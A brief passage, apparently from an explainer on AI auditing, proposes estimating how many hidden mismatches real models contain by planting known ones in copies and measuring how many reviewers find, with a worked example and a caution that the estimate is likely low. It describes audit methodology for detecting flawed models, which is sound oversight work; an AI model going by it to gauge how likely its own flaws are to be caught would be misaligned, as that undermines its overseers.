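Researchers could estimate how many mismatches real models contain by planting others in copies of them. If reviewers found 15 of 20 planted mismatches (75%) and 6 genuine ones, the models would probably contain about 8 genuine mismatches in total. The true number could well be higher, because researchers can plant only the kinds of mismatch they already know about, and those are likely to be the easiest to find.
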